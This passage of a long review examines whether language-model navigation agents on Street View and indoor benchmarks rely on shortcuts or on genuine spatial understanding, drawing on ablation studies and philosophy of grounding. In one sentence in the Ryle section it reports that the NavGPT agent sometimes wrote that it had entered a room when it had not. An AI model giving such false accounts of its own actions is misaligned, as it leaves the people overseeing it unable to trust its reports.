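This result counts against the simplest form of the rival view, that the agent matches landmark names, because the agent kept most of its success on the Map2seq routes when those names were removed. But the verbaliser still reported the intersections, and an agent can follow an instruction such as "right at the second light, then left" by counting them. A model trained on thousands of routes could also learn how far beyond the last turn a route tends to end, and a stop one node away from the goal is still scored as a success.

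An earlier experiment suggests that the intersections were the crucial cue. Schumann and Riezler trained an agent that received images and the number of streets leaving each node. It completed 30.3% of Map2seq routes in an unfamiliar part of the city with images and 30.5% without them. When they removed both the images and the street counts, completion fell to 5.5%. An agent with images but no street counts completed only 7.1%.

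Schumann and Riezler also found a likely reason why landmarks matter more in Touchdown than in Map2seq, which is that only Touchdown has an initial orientation task. They divided Touchdown's routes into three tasks, supplied the correct moves for two of them and measured success on the third. Without images, success at the initial orientation fell from 84.1% to 60.5%. Success at stopping hardly changed, from 35.2% to 34.0%, and success at choosing directions rose from 52.4% to 57.9%.

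None of this shows what GPT-4 relied on. Each fine-tuned Llama had around 6,000 routes to learn from, so it could learn to use landmarks or do without them, while GPT-4 had only two. GPT-4 may have relied heavily on the landmark sentences or used them badly. Finding out would require deleting them from GPT-4's prompts.

Other trained agents also made little use of landmarks outdoors. In *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021) hid words in the Touchdown instructions given to three agents. Hiding direction words such as "left" and "stop" reduced completion by 45 to 90%, depending on the agent, compared with 8 to 23% for the same number of random words. Hiding object words reduced it by 6 to 36%, less than hiding equally many random words did. Indoors, both kinds of word mattered more than random ones.

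A different type of indoor agent had the opposite bias. *Which way is 'right'?* (2023) reports that models that rank whole candidate paths attend almost only to nouns and ignore spatial words. Shortcuts therefore vary with the task and the type of agent, so GPT-4 may not have the same ones as agents trained on these datasets.

### How a few decisions add up to a route

The walk-forward rule, the simplest baseline in the Street View tests, does better than random directions on key point accuracy, although Schumann and colleagues show its score only in a plot. The rule can never complete a route with a turn, but it gets some key points right because going straight is the correct decision at many intersections. For example, on an invented route that starts in the right direction, goes straight through two intersections, turns right at a third and then stops, the rule gets three of five key points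 right, or 60%.

A habit of going forward would also produce scores like Llama 2's, which combine moderate key point accuracy with almost no completed routes.

The earlier estimates of completion assumed five independent key points per route. If an agent without such a habit makes only four real decisions, each with 70% accuracy, it would complete about 24% of routes (0.70⁴). The next table assumes four decisions for two of the models.

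| Model and dataset | Key points right (p) | Predicted completion (p⁴) | Actual completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Touchdown | 48.3% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
| Llama 2, Map2seq | 57.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4, Touchdown | 56.1% | 9.9% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4, Map2seq | 70.1% | 24.1% | 23.1% |

The prediction is very close for GPT-4, but this is partly luck. Every Map2seq route has at least three intersections, so it has at least five key points, counting the start and the goal. Four decisions is a reasonable minimum only if the start doesn't count as one, because the agent already faces the right way. No single number of decisions fits both models. Six would give 3.7% for Llama 2 on Map2seq, close to its actual rate, but only 11.9% for GPT-4. At least one of the models must therefore make errors that are not independent.

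The calculation matters most for judging GPT-4 against chance. GPT-4 scores 10% on Touchdown and random moves score near zero, but an agent that moves at random has to get dozens of moves right, whereas a script that goes forward by default makes real decisions at only a handful of points. To match GPT-4 on Map2seq, such a script would need to be right 69% of the time at each of four decisions, or 75% of the time at each of five. On Touchdown, it would need to be right only 56 to 63% of the time. These accuracies are not high for a script that is given every intersection and landmark.

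### Agents that lack an input

Researchers doubted what navigation scores measure before there were text-driven agents. Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, took the agent released with Room-to-Room and trained versions of it without images, without the instruction, or without both. All versions still received their own previous action and a signal for which moves were possible. The table gives success rates in unfamiliar buildings under two training methods.

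| Inputs | Trained on correct moves only | Trained on its own moves |
|---|---|---|
| Images and instruction | 19.6% | 21.8% |
| Instruction only | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| Images only | 16.6% | 13.3% |
| Neither | 17.1% | 3.2% |

In the first column, the agent without images beat the full agent, and even the agent with neither input succeeded on 17% of routes. Thomason and colleagues traced this to regularities in the routes. For example, a left turn rarely follows a right turn, so an agent can learn a plausible sequence of moves without reading or seeing anything. In the second column, where agents acted on their own choices during training and so saw more of each building, the full agent was clearly ahead. Vision was useful in this task, but a success rate of around 20% did not prove that an agent had used it. Thomason and colleagues recommended that researchers always report separate results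 without vision and without language.

Recent versions of this test give very different results for different tasks. In *EmbodiedBench* (2025), GPT-4o completed 58.0% of one set of household tasks without images and 56.3% with them. In navigation, its success rate fell from 57.7% to 17.4% without images, and from 55% to zero on the longest tasks. The household agent without images still received text feedback on its actions and worked examples in its prompt, both of which mattered in other tests.

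Training can also teach a model to exploit patterns in a test. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, studied a benchmark of questions about videos of rooms. More than half of its counting questions had the answer "2". They fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions generated from the same templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so nearly all of the improvement was possible without the video.

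The fine-tuned Llama without landmarks may have benefited in the same way from thousands of routes through similar streets. GPT-4 had little chance to do so with only two examples, which supports the claim that its skill came from general training. Brown and colleagues also describe a second kind of shortcut that relies on general knowledge, such as guessing the height of a refrigerator without seeing it. GPT-4 could likewise guess that most moves in a street are "forward", but that guess would not tell it where to turn.

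On some tests, models cannot beat chance by guessing from the questions alone. In *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026), models without the video scored between 22% and 26% on a group of four-choice questions about physical tasks, where chance is 25%. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), Makowski, Gode and colleagues altered the inputs of four newer navigation agents trained on images and found that instructions, current views and remembered views all influenced the agents' moves. They also marked the parts of each view that a person would consider relevant to the next move. Of the 1% of pixels that most influenced an agent, only 48 to 66% lay in those parts. An agent can therefore use all its inputs and still respond to much that is irrelevant to the route.

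### Whether following cues is a fault

Defenders of the agents can reply that people also find their way by instructions and landmarks. The people who wrote Touchdown's instructions saw arrows in Street View that showed where the streets led, and Schumann and colleagues cite this as their reason for reporting intersections to the model. People complete 92% of Touchdown routes, according to figures collected by Zhu and colleagues, and nobody takes their use of landmarks as evidence that they lack situated competence. Receiving the cues in words does not rule out spatial ability either. *LTD-Bench* (2025) cites studies in which people blind from birth developed robust spatial cognition through verbal descriptions and touch.

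This reply is right that using cues is not a failure in itself, but it does not settle whether the model or the software around it deserves credit for the navigation. A person who follows the Touchdown instruction finds the bench, judges which side it is on and notices the intersection. In VELMA, software does all three for the model. The fair comparison would be with a person in a closed room who hears the same sentences by telephone and answers "left" or "forward". That person could picture the street and keep track of the turns, or just work through the instruction line by line. On an easy route, both methods would produce the same answers.

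The interface cannot fully explain GPT-4's results either, because Llama 2 completed far fewer routes with the same verbaliser. A supporter of the rival view can answer that GPT-4 may just be better at keeping its place in the instruction, without tracking where it is in the street. This is the most defensible version of the rival view, and the standard routes give little evidence against it because the landmarks usually appear in the order in which the instruction mentions them.

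The main evidence against this view is that GPT-4 sometimes walked past the goal and then turned back. An agent that only followed the instructions line by line would have no obvious reason to do that. But some instructions include a landmark that means the walker has gone too far, and on those routes GPT-4 could also have turned back because it read the instructions carefully. Without a record of the instructions, we can't use these runs to decide between the two views.

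An agent can match a landmark without following the route when it sees the right kind of object in the wrong place. This still happens to much stronger agents that have no verbaliser. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation*, gave GPT-6 Astra only camera images and basic movements, and it succeeded on 81.3% of 100 indoor routes without ready-made landmark sentences. In some failed runs, however, it found plausible matches for the landmarks while straying far from the route.

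## Whether navigation learned from text could be understanding

Philosophers disagree about whether a model that navigates from text could understand where it is going. Some think words learned only from other words are not about anything, however well a program uses them. Others think understanding requires a body, or the right kind of training, and a few think thought doesn't require senses.

Most of their arguments concern text-only models, so GPT-4, which also trained on images, is an awkward example. A better one is the small Llama model, trained on text, that Schumann and colleagues then fine-tuned on written records of routes. The table shows what this agent has and lacks in four respects that matter to the philosophers.

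| | What the agent has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Position | a node and a heading in the environment's records | any access to them except through the verbaliser's sentences |
| Feedback | a new observation after each move, and training that included its own mistakes | any effect on the street itself |
| Body | five action words | limbs, senses, size and effort |
| Something at stake | a score that researchers write down | anything that goes better or worse for the agent |

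Navigation scores do not measure consciousness, which is a separate question from understanding. *Language Writ Large* (2024), a dialogue between the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad and GPT-4, distinguishes the problem of how words get their meaning from the "hard problem" of why there is any experience at all. Understanding a route here means grasping what the words of the instruction are about and acting on it. A program might conceivably do this without experiencing anything. Being conscious is also not enough, since people in unfamiliar places often misunderstand directions.

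### Words that lead only to other words

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) asks how anyone could learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, which defines each unknown character using other unknown characters. A person who already speaks another language might manage it, as cryptologists have with ancient scripts, by using their knowledge of what people tend to write about. Harnad thought that someone with no first language would only ever get from one meaningless symbol to another, and that a computer manipulating symbols by their shapes is in the same position. In his view, the meaning of the computer's output is in the minds of its readers, as the meaning of a book is.

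He built on the philosopher John Searle's 1980 "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules about the shapes of the characters. The answers look competent from outside, but the person doesn't understand them.

Harnad's remedy starts with discrimination, which means judging whether two inputs differ and by how much, and identification, which means giving the same name to everything in a category. To identify horses, a system needs an internal filter that keeps only the features of sensory input that separate horses from everything else. Once "horse" and "stripes" each have such a filter, a person who has never seen a zebra could recognise one from the definition "a horse with stripes". A definition can therefore ground a new word, but only if the words in the definition are already grounded.

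VELMA, the Street View system, contains something like Harnad's filter in CLIP, the program that checks each view for landmarks. But CLIP is separate from the language model, which receives a landmark's name only after CLIP has found the landmark. VELMA as a whole can sometimes find a yellow truck in a photograph, but its language model cannot. Before VELMA existed, Harnad criticised the idea of building a symbol-manipulating module by itself and connecting it to devices that "see", because picking out the right objects is most of the problem.

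One reply is that Harnad's problem depends on an outdated picture of AI. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls it ill-posed because it assumes a ready-made system of symbols that somebody must then attach to the world. Language models are neural networks, which do not count as symbol systems under Harnad's own definition. This reply is weak, though. Such networks turn words into lists of numbers, and, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out, numbers derived only from text seem no closer to the world than the text was. The original argument is also still used. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies it to text in general, arguing that text is as ungrounded as any other symbols.

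Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), directed a similar argument at language models. They define meaning as a relation

M ⊆ E × I

that is, a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is the communicative intent that a speaker can use it for. Understanding is getting from e to i. A model that trains only on text sees one half of each pair, so they argue that it has no way of learning the relation.

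Bender and Koller illustrate this with a hyper-intelligent octopus. Two castaways on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph. The octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It can manage small talk, but when the other castaway sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never encountered a stick. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea.

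Giving directions resembles the bear case more than the small talk. Suppose the castaway is lost and telegraphs that the path forks, with a tall rock on her left. A useful answer has to suit her position on an island the octopus has never seen. By Bender and Koller's reasoning, the octopus should sooner or later send her the wrong way. Yet text-driven agents often give the right answer at a fork, and language models have also become good at answering questions about catapults. Coelho Mollo and Millière noted in 2023 that models often gave plausible replies to such questions. They therefore retold the story with an octopus that the castaways might never detect, but whose messages still seem to mean nothing.

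In the 2020 version, the octopus fails because it lacks meaning. The 2023 version still holds that the octopus lacks meaning but allows that it may succeed at everything, so no navigation score could count against the claim.

Bender and Koller's own version is also hard to apply to the fine-tuned Llama, because it covers only models trained on pure form. They imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub and then asked to run a program, which they think it could not do. Colleagues objected that the code contains unit tests, which state what a program should output for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner equipped to interpret those tests would have "partial grounding". Llama's training routes pair instructions with correct moves in much the same way, so its success does not contradict them. But ordinary web text also pairs words with actions, in route descriptions,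 game records and travel diaries. If all of these count as more than form, few language models have been trained on form alone.

### Cognition as bodily engagement

Rodney Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Representation*, described mobile robots that worked unsupervised in ordinary offices. Each robot consisted of independent parts that ran in parallel and connected perception directly to action. No central part built a model of the room and planned a path through it. *Brooks*, a page of notes from the University at Buffalo, quotes his slogan "Use the world as its own model." For example, a robot that keeps sensing a wall does not have to remember where the wall is.

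By this standard, the interesting work is done before a text-driven agent starts, because a description such as "There is a pharmacy slightly to your left" already divides the street into named objects and gives their directions. In one respect, however, the agent does use its surroundings as Brooks recommended. When GPT-4 read that a blue bench was on the wrong side, it could turn round and read the next observation instead of calculating where the bench would be after a turn.

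The best reply to Brooks is that some tasks require representations. According to the University at Buffalo's notes, memory, reasoning and taking advice all do, because they require concepts. Following a route instruction is taking advice about places that are out of sight. An agent told to "turn right after the park" can't perceive the park when it sets out, so it needs a representation of it.

Brooks may not have rejected representation altogether. *Intelligence without Representation*, a later historical review with nearly the same title as his own paper, quotes him saying that critics took him to advocate no representation at all. Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, argues that Brooks's robots contain as much or as little representation as traditional AI, and that what distinguishes them is their lack of central control. If so, the text-driven agent differs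 from those robots mainly because one model makes every decision.

The environment may not have to be physical, either. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, argues that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for studying complete agents, and proposes using real software environments such as operating systems and databases. A Street View graph is a more limited environment than either, because an agent that moves down a photographed street leaves it unchanged, whereas a program that deletes a file changes something other programs depend on.

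Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch went further in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). According to the summary on Thompson's website, they see cognition as the "bringing forth" of a world through embodied action, rather than a mind's grasp of an independent outside world. In a passage that a reader quotes on Goodreads, they write that cognition depends on the experience that comes from having a body with sensorimotor capacities, that those capacities belong to a wider biological, psychological and cultural context, and that perception and action evolved together.

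A kerb shows why someone might believe that understanding navigation requires a body. It is an obstacle to a person in a wheelchair, a step to a walker and a seat to a tired child, and you can't tell which it is from a description of the street that ignores bodies. In the navigation tests, people have already made such choices based on their own bodies. They decided that streets consist of nodes ten metres apart, that five actions are enough, and that a fire hydrant is worth mentioning. The model, which does not walk, receives a world that people have arranged for walkers.

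Thompson's *sensorimotor subjectivity* (2012) also emphasises the agent's autonomy, which is more than its bodily contact with things, and criticises a rival account of perceptual experience for neglecting it. An animal that loses its way may starve, so it has its own reasons to get the route right. When the Llama agent gets lost, its run ends, and a larger score penalty would matter only to the researchers. But the paper is about conscious experience, so we cannot assume that understanding directions also requires autonomy.

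### Thinking without senses

The philosopher David Chalmers disputes the idea that thought depends on senses or bodies. *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (Chalmers, 2024), which he first gave as an address in January 2023, challenges the argument that language models lack genuine thought because genuine thought requires senses and they have none.

Chalmers mainly disputes the second premise. He asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense or even form images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a related case, a floating man who comes into existence fully formed in mid-air, with his sight covered and his limbs apart, and who would still affirm that he exists. The floating man is not quite a pure thinker, because he could see if someone uncovered his eyes. Chalmers therefore imagines an AI system with no inputs at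 all that judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many primes. Such a system seems conceivable, and Chalmers takes that as a reason to think it is possible unless something rules it out.

Chalmers then examines what might rule out a pure thinker, including theories of embodied and enactive cognition. Each has a strong version, in which all thinking depends on the body or on action, and a weak version, in which some thinking does. He finds the weak versions much more plausible, and only the strong ones would exclude a pure thinker. This argument works well for arithmetic, but finding one's way is among the kinds of thinking most likely to depend on a body, so someone who denies that a text-only model understands a route needs only the weak version.

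Chalmers himself concedes a good deal on this point when he asks what his pure thinker could grasp if it also had language. This "thinker/talker" could come to think about Barack Obama from sentences about him, because other people's use of the name leads back to the man. It could presumably think about Manhattan for the same reason. But it would have only a partial grasp of "red", of concepts of bodily action and, arguably, of spatial concepts. It could have a structural or mathematical conception of space, without the part that comes from perceiving space.

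A structural conception is enough for some tasks, such as working out that turning round puts a bench on the other side, or that four right turns restore the original heading. On Chalmers's account, then, a text-only model could in principle understand a route's layout without fully grasping the word "left". His argument does not show that any actual model does so, and he says explicitly that he has answered only one of the objections to thought in language models.

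Chalmers also asks why only an image should count as sensory input when a powerful model may process the image and a full textual translation of it in very similar ways. He is tentatively inclined to say that processing such translations is a kind of sensing. If he is right, a verbaliser that describes streets in text could in principle give a language model a sense, though VELMA's brief template sentences are far from a full translation.

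### The comparison with people blind from birth

People who have been blind from birth can talk sensibly about colours, views and distant mountains, and much of what they know about visual things comes from language. This seems to support the case that text-only models could understand what they describe, and it does refute the claim that one must have seen something to speak about it with any understanding. Chalmers makes a similar point with Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows all the physics of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She can use the word "red" knowledgeably, although she doesn't fully understand it until she leaves.

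The comparison is much weaker for space, because blind people who have no experience of colour still walk through rooms, touch walls, hear traffic and feel their bodies turn. The studies cited in *LTD-Bench* attribute blind people's understanding of space to touch as well as verbal descriptions. In Harnad's terms, a blind person has directly grounded words, such as "door", "near" and "left", and can use them to understand a description of an unfamiliar building, whereas the Llama agent has no such words to start from.

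No known person has acquired spatial understanding from language alone, but the human cases don't clearly show that it is impossible. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, is sometimes cited, but Chalmers points out that she had touch, smell, taste and her bodily senses, and that she was not born deaf or blind. He knows of nobody who has lacked every sense from birth, and he thinks it very likely that such a person would never develop thought. Even if he is right, that wouldn't show that a program needs senses to think, because a human brain may need stimulation to develop for biological reasons that don't apply to programs.

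### Grounding through training

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model's internal states need a connection to the world, but they think training can supply one without senses or a body. They first separate five things that people call grounding. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example for "pharmacy" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and the thing it is about | the word and the shop on the corner |
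| Sensorimotor | a word and sensory or motor representations | the word and a stored image of a green cross |
| Relational | a word and other words | "pharmacy" and "medicine" |
| Communicative | the interpretations of two speakers | a writer and a walker agree which shop they mean |
| Epistemic | a word and stored information | the word and an entry in a map database |

They argue that only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem. The other four kinds of grounding connect one representation to another, which doesn't explain how any representation comes to be about a shop. Harnad's own solution leaves the same question open, since something must also make a sensory image an image of a horse.

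They take two conditions for reference from philosophical theories of representation. The first is that the internal state carries information about what it refers to, as smoke carries information about fire. The second is that a history of learning or selection has given the state a function, which it can fail to perform. For example, certain neurons in the visual cortex evolved to detect edges, and they misrepresent the scene if they fire when no edge is there.

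A text-only model can meet the first condition through the people who wrote its training text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their word for it still refers to it because they learned the word through a chain of speakers that leads back to the substance. The second condition is harder to meet, because predicting the next word is a purely linguistic job. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can gain a job that concerns the world through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank its answers and further training favours the kind they prefer. If the raters reward truthfulness, the model acquires the job of producing statements that match the world. More tentatively, they suggest that worked examples in a prompt can sometimes set such a standard temporarily.

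According to one argument, controlling a body does not by itself ground a language model. The example given is SayCan, a system in which a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The robot's successes and failures never change the model, so they do not contribute to its grounding. Similarly, GPT-4's weights did not change when it followed a route in Manhattan, so following the route could not have given it any lasting connection to the street.

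The fine-tuned Llama is a better candidate because it was trained on moves that were correct for the agent's actual node and heading. In a similar case, Hill and colleagues used rewards to teach an agent the names of objects in a virtual room. Coelho Mollo and Millière have little doubt that this agent's words are grounded relative to the virtual world. By the same reasoning, Llama's "left" could be grounded relative to the street graph.

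One complication is that when a model answers "left", it is choosing a move, and moves are not true or false. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise this point about SayCan's steps. A statement should fit the world, whereas a goal succeeds when the world changes to fit it. For a clear case of reference, the model would need an internal state that could be mistaken, such as one meaning roughly "the pharmacy is on my left". Finding out whether models have such states would require experiments on their internals.

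Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training on video as well as text would not necessarily help. They imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear, feel and do. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would have extremely rich sensorimotor representations, but it would still only be predicting records of other people's dealings with the world, as a language model does.

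The weak point in Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument is its reliance on raters, who reward text that they believe is true. If a rater wrongly thinks that the library is north of the park, training pushes the model towards that error, so one could say that the model's function is to win approval and that truth is a by-product. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply in part that a state can have the function of being accurate and still often be inaccurate. Training on navigation avoids the problem because whether the agent is at the goal node doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

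Even if this argument succeeds, it would not show that language models understand anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they do not address that question. Neurons that represent edges do not understand edges, and they think something similar may be true of a language model's internal states.

### Knowing how to find the way

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. A person can know which corner the pharmacy is on and still be hopeless at getting there. Ryle denied that skill consists in consulting facts or rules before acting. Consulting a rule also takes skill, so it would require consulting a further rule, and so on without end.

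Ryle held that people show a skill in what they do across varied circumstances. A skilled person adjusts to new conditions and corrects mistakes, rather than repeating the same performance out of habit. This is close to the definition of situated competence, so Ryle's position is the most favourable to text-driven agents. The baseline that always walks forward has only a habit, but an agent that turns back after passing the goal shows at least the beginnings of a skill, if it does so reliably and in unfamiliar places. NavGPT sometimes wrote that it had entered a room when it had not. Such false commentary is less damaging on Ryle's view, because skilled people are often bad at describing what they do.

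A passenger who reads the map and tells the driver where to turn knows how to navigate, even if the passenger cannot drive. So the fact that a text-only model produces the word "left" without turning left does not show that it lacks know-how. If it has any, it is the kind the passenger has. However, the passenger also sees the surroundings, whereas in VELMA the model relies on the verbaliser to describe them.

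Chalmers takes a middle view. He thinks text-only models have at best a sort of knowledge-that, which he relates to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's older criticism that disembodied AI lacks practical know-how. But he adds that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to adapt a text-only model's representations for embodied action with brief further training, which suggests that the two kinds of knowledge are closely related in these systems. The Street View results partly fit this, since the fine-tuned Llama completed far more routes than Llama 2 did with two examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning may have turned knowledge about streets into skill, or it may have taught the model regularities in the routes.

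### Which positions a navigation result could refute

Bender and Koller come closest to making a testable prediction. They write that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test", so a text-only model that navigated well under strict controls would count against their view, though they could still reply that the test was not sensitive enough. They discuss a similar case in translation. If a program trained on unpaired texts in two languages came to translate as well as one trained on paired sentences, they write, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead show that accurate translation requires no understanding. One could likewise argue that following directions requires no understanding.

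GPT-6 Astra's success on indoor routes provides some evidence on Brooks's bet about engineering, since it shows that competent navigation does not require a robot made of many independent parts. The result leaves open how much such a model relies on an internal picture of the building and how much it relies on checking its surroundings as it goes.

No navigation score could refute Chalmers's claim that pure thinkers are possible, but he also makes a prediction that could fail. If two sufficiently powerful models receive the same information in training, one as text and the other partly as images, the images should give no advantage on tasks posed in words. A persistent advantage on routes described in text would be evidence against this prediction. The experiment would be hard to run because someone would have to put everything in the images into words.

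Harnad's behavioural test is whether a system can discriminate, identify and describe the things its symbols refer to. A model that receives only text fails the sensory part of this test, however well it navigates. The test can still be used to compare complete systems, and a robot that found its own landmarks could pass more of it than VELMA does. *Language Writ Large* similarly distinguishes a Turing test of conversation alone from one that also covers a person's abilities to perceive and act.

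*The Embodied Mind* ties cognition to having a body, so by its definition a text-only model cannot have cognition, regardless of its test scores. Its view still leads to a testable prediction that text-only models should do worst where navigation depends on bodily facts that people rarely write down, such as whether a gap is wide enough to squeeze through with a suitcase. Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of reference is also largely a matter of definition, but an experiment could check their assumption that feedback training makes a model's internal states follow the truth when it differs from what raters approve of.

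Experiments can settle more on Ryle's position than on the others. Researchers can find out whether an agent adapts to new streets, new wording and new goals, and for Ryle there would be nothing more to discover about its know-how. The result will not change the mind of someone who thinks understanding requires more than this ability to adapt.

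## Whether models can build a layout from described observations

An agent that only keeps its place in a route instruction would be lost without the instruction. But a person who has spent a few minutes walking around a flat can point from the kitchen to the bathroom, even if they have never walked straight from one to the other. If language models mostly match phrases, they should fail at this kind of task, because they have to combine several sentences to get the answer.

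Early results suggested that language models fail to build a layout from described observations. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) tested eight models, including GPT-4, on prompts adapted from experiments with people. In one prompt, a lobby leads to rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, which has 10 dollars, and room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, which has 50 dollars. The models then read that room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. The best first choice is now room 1, although no sentence describes the whole new route. The models managed simpler tasks that only required remembering a route, but on others they invented connections between rooms or went round in loops. *How language models extrapolate outside the training data* (2024) reports that no tested model reasoned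 with a "cognitive map" of a text maze when given up to four examples in the prompt. Models specially trained to use this method could handle mazes larger than those in their training data.

### Twelve objects in three rooms

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in much more detail in *Theory of Space*. They generated 100 scenes, each with three connected rooms measuring six squares by six and containing four objects each. Every object has whole-number coordinates, and most questions depend on where objects are or which way they face. The agent is given the names of all 12 objects and the number of rooms, but has to find out the rest. It can go to an object in view, turn by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or look at the 90 degrees in front of it, and it has at most 20 steps.

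Each scene has two versions, so that when a model looks around, it receives either a rendered image or a text description, such as a chair being "front-left and near". The text version removes errors of vision, so the difference between a model's results on the two gives an idea of how much trouble it has with seeing and how much with layout. However, all the models tested are multimodal, so the caveat about GPT-4's training on images applies to them too.

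The descriptions are deliberately coarse. "Near" means up to two squares away, "mid" means more than two and up to four, and "front-left" means between 22.5 and 45 degrees to the left of straight ahead. In an invented example, an agent starts at (0, 0) and reads three descriptions:

| Position | Facing | Description |
|---|---|---|
| start | north | lamp: front, near |
| start | east | sofa: front-left, mid |
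| at the lamp | east | sofa: front, mid |

The first description puts the lamp at (0, 1) or (0, 2). The third description puts the sofa three or four squares due east of the lamp, so the sofa is at (3, 1), (4, 1), (3, 2) or (4, 2). The second description rules out (3, 1) and (4, 1) because they are less than 22.5 degrees to the left for someone at the start facing east. It also rules out (4, 2) because that square is about 4.5 squares away, too far for "mid". The sofa is therefore at (3, 2) and the lamp at (0, 2), although no single description gives either position.

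Zhang and colleagues measure how much an agent's observations have settled as

E = 1 − Σ log₂ Cᵢ / (N log₂ M)

where N is the number of objects, M is the number of squares each could occupy at the outset, and Cᵢ is the number still possible for object i. In the example, on a map of 400 squares, the first and third descriptions alone leave two squares for the lamp and four for the sofa, so E is about 0.83. The second description raises it to 1.

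The model has to combine the observations itself, which not every exploration test requires. In *LLMs for Text-Based Exploration and Navigation under Partial Observability* (Sandfuchs, Melchert and Frochte, 2026), nine models steered a robot through grids drawn in text characters, where each move revealed the squares around the robot. Models trained for step-by-step reasoning reliably reached the goal. But after each move the software redrew the whole explored area and marked the robot's position, so the models only had to use the partial map it had built.

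### What the models could answer

After exploring each scene, the models in *Theory of Space* answered nine types of question, three of each type. The first five types in the table concern routes and viewpoints, and the last four concern the layout as a whole. The table gives percentage scores for the text version when the model or person chose their own moves.

| What the question asks for | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | People |
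|---|---|---|---|
| Compass direction and distance from one object to another | 68.8 | 78.0 | 87.8 |
| Where an object is, as seen from another object | 70.5 | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Which object one is standing at, given a view | 80.3 | 90.6 | 100.0 |
| The view after a given series of moves | 71.0 | 75.3 | 85.5 |
| A series of moves that leads to a given view | 53.7 | 76.3 | 86.8 |
| Coordinates of the objects | 77.9 | 81.0 | 66.6 |
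| The order in which one would face objects during a full turn | 81.0 | 94.0 | 100.0 |
| The view from given coordinates | 79.1 | 83.3 | 95.6 |
| The coordinates from which one gets a given view | 66.0 | 76.2 | 75.8 |
| Average | 72.0 | 81.5 | 86.7 |

These scores are hard to explain by phrase matching alone, because the questions are open-ended and most of the answers appear nowhere in the descriptions. GPT-5.2 did worst on the task closest to planning a route, which was finding a series of moves that leads to a given view.

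The comparison with people is much less certain, because only three people took part, in five text scenes. Gemini 3 Pro's five-point deficit could easily disappear with more participants. With aids such as protractors and compasses, people averaged 99.0%, so a careful reader can work out the answers.

### Exploring and reading about exploration

An agent can fail these questions because it explored badly or reasoned badly about what it found. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues also gave the models a record of a scripted program's exploration. They call this the passive setting, and they call the setting in which models choose their own moves the active setting.

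| Average score (%) | Text, active | Text, passive | Images, active | Images, passive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.0 | 90.4 | 46.0 | 57.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.5 | 86.5 | 57.3 | 60.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.9 | 73.6 | 29.6 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 36.8 | 45.6 | 21.3 | 24.9 |
| People | 86.7 | – | 96.4 | – |

GPT-5.2's 90.4% is the best evidence in the experiment that a model can combine partial views into a usable layout. The program helped by eliminating possible positions, much as in the lamp example, and choosing the views that would resolve the most uncertainty. But it gave GPT-5.2 only the resulting descriptions, which the model had to combine itself.

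Choosing where to look was harder for GPT-5.2. When it worked from the records of a simpler script, which looks in all four directions in every room and needed about nine steps, it still scored 83.9%. When it explored for itself, it took 11.4 steps on average and scored only 72.0%. It tended to go straight to any new door it saw, leaving the current room half explored, and it often stopped too early. Gemini 3 Pro usually scanned its surroundings before moving on, and its score fell much less when it explored for itself.

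Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gap between active and passive scores grows with the number of rooms. In the text version, this holds for GPT-5.2, whose gap rose from 14.5 points with two rooms to 20.5 with four, but not for Gemini 3 Pro, whose gap shrank from 6.1 points to 3.5.

The image scores give some support to the rival view. GPT-5.2 scored 26 points lower when it had to judge directions and distances from pictures of the same rooms instead of reading them in text, whereas people did better with pictures. Software that describes a street in words therefore does work that a model might do badly. This doesn't show that the software also works out the layout, because in this experiment it described only one view at a time.

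The scenes leave out part of what a cognitive map is for. No set of rooms forms a loop, so there is only one route between any two rooms, and the models never had to find a shortcut or get around a blocked door. Momennejad and colleagues tested both, but on models that are now very old.

### The maps that models wrote

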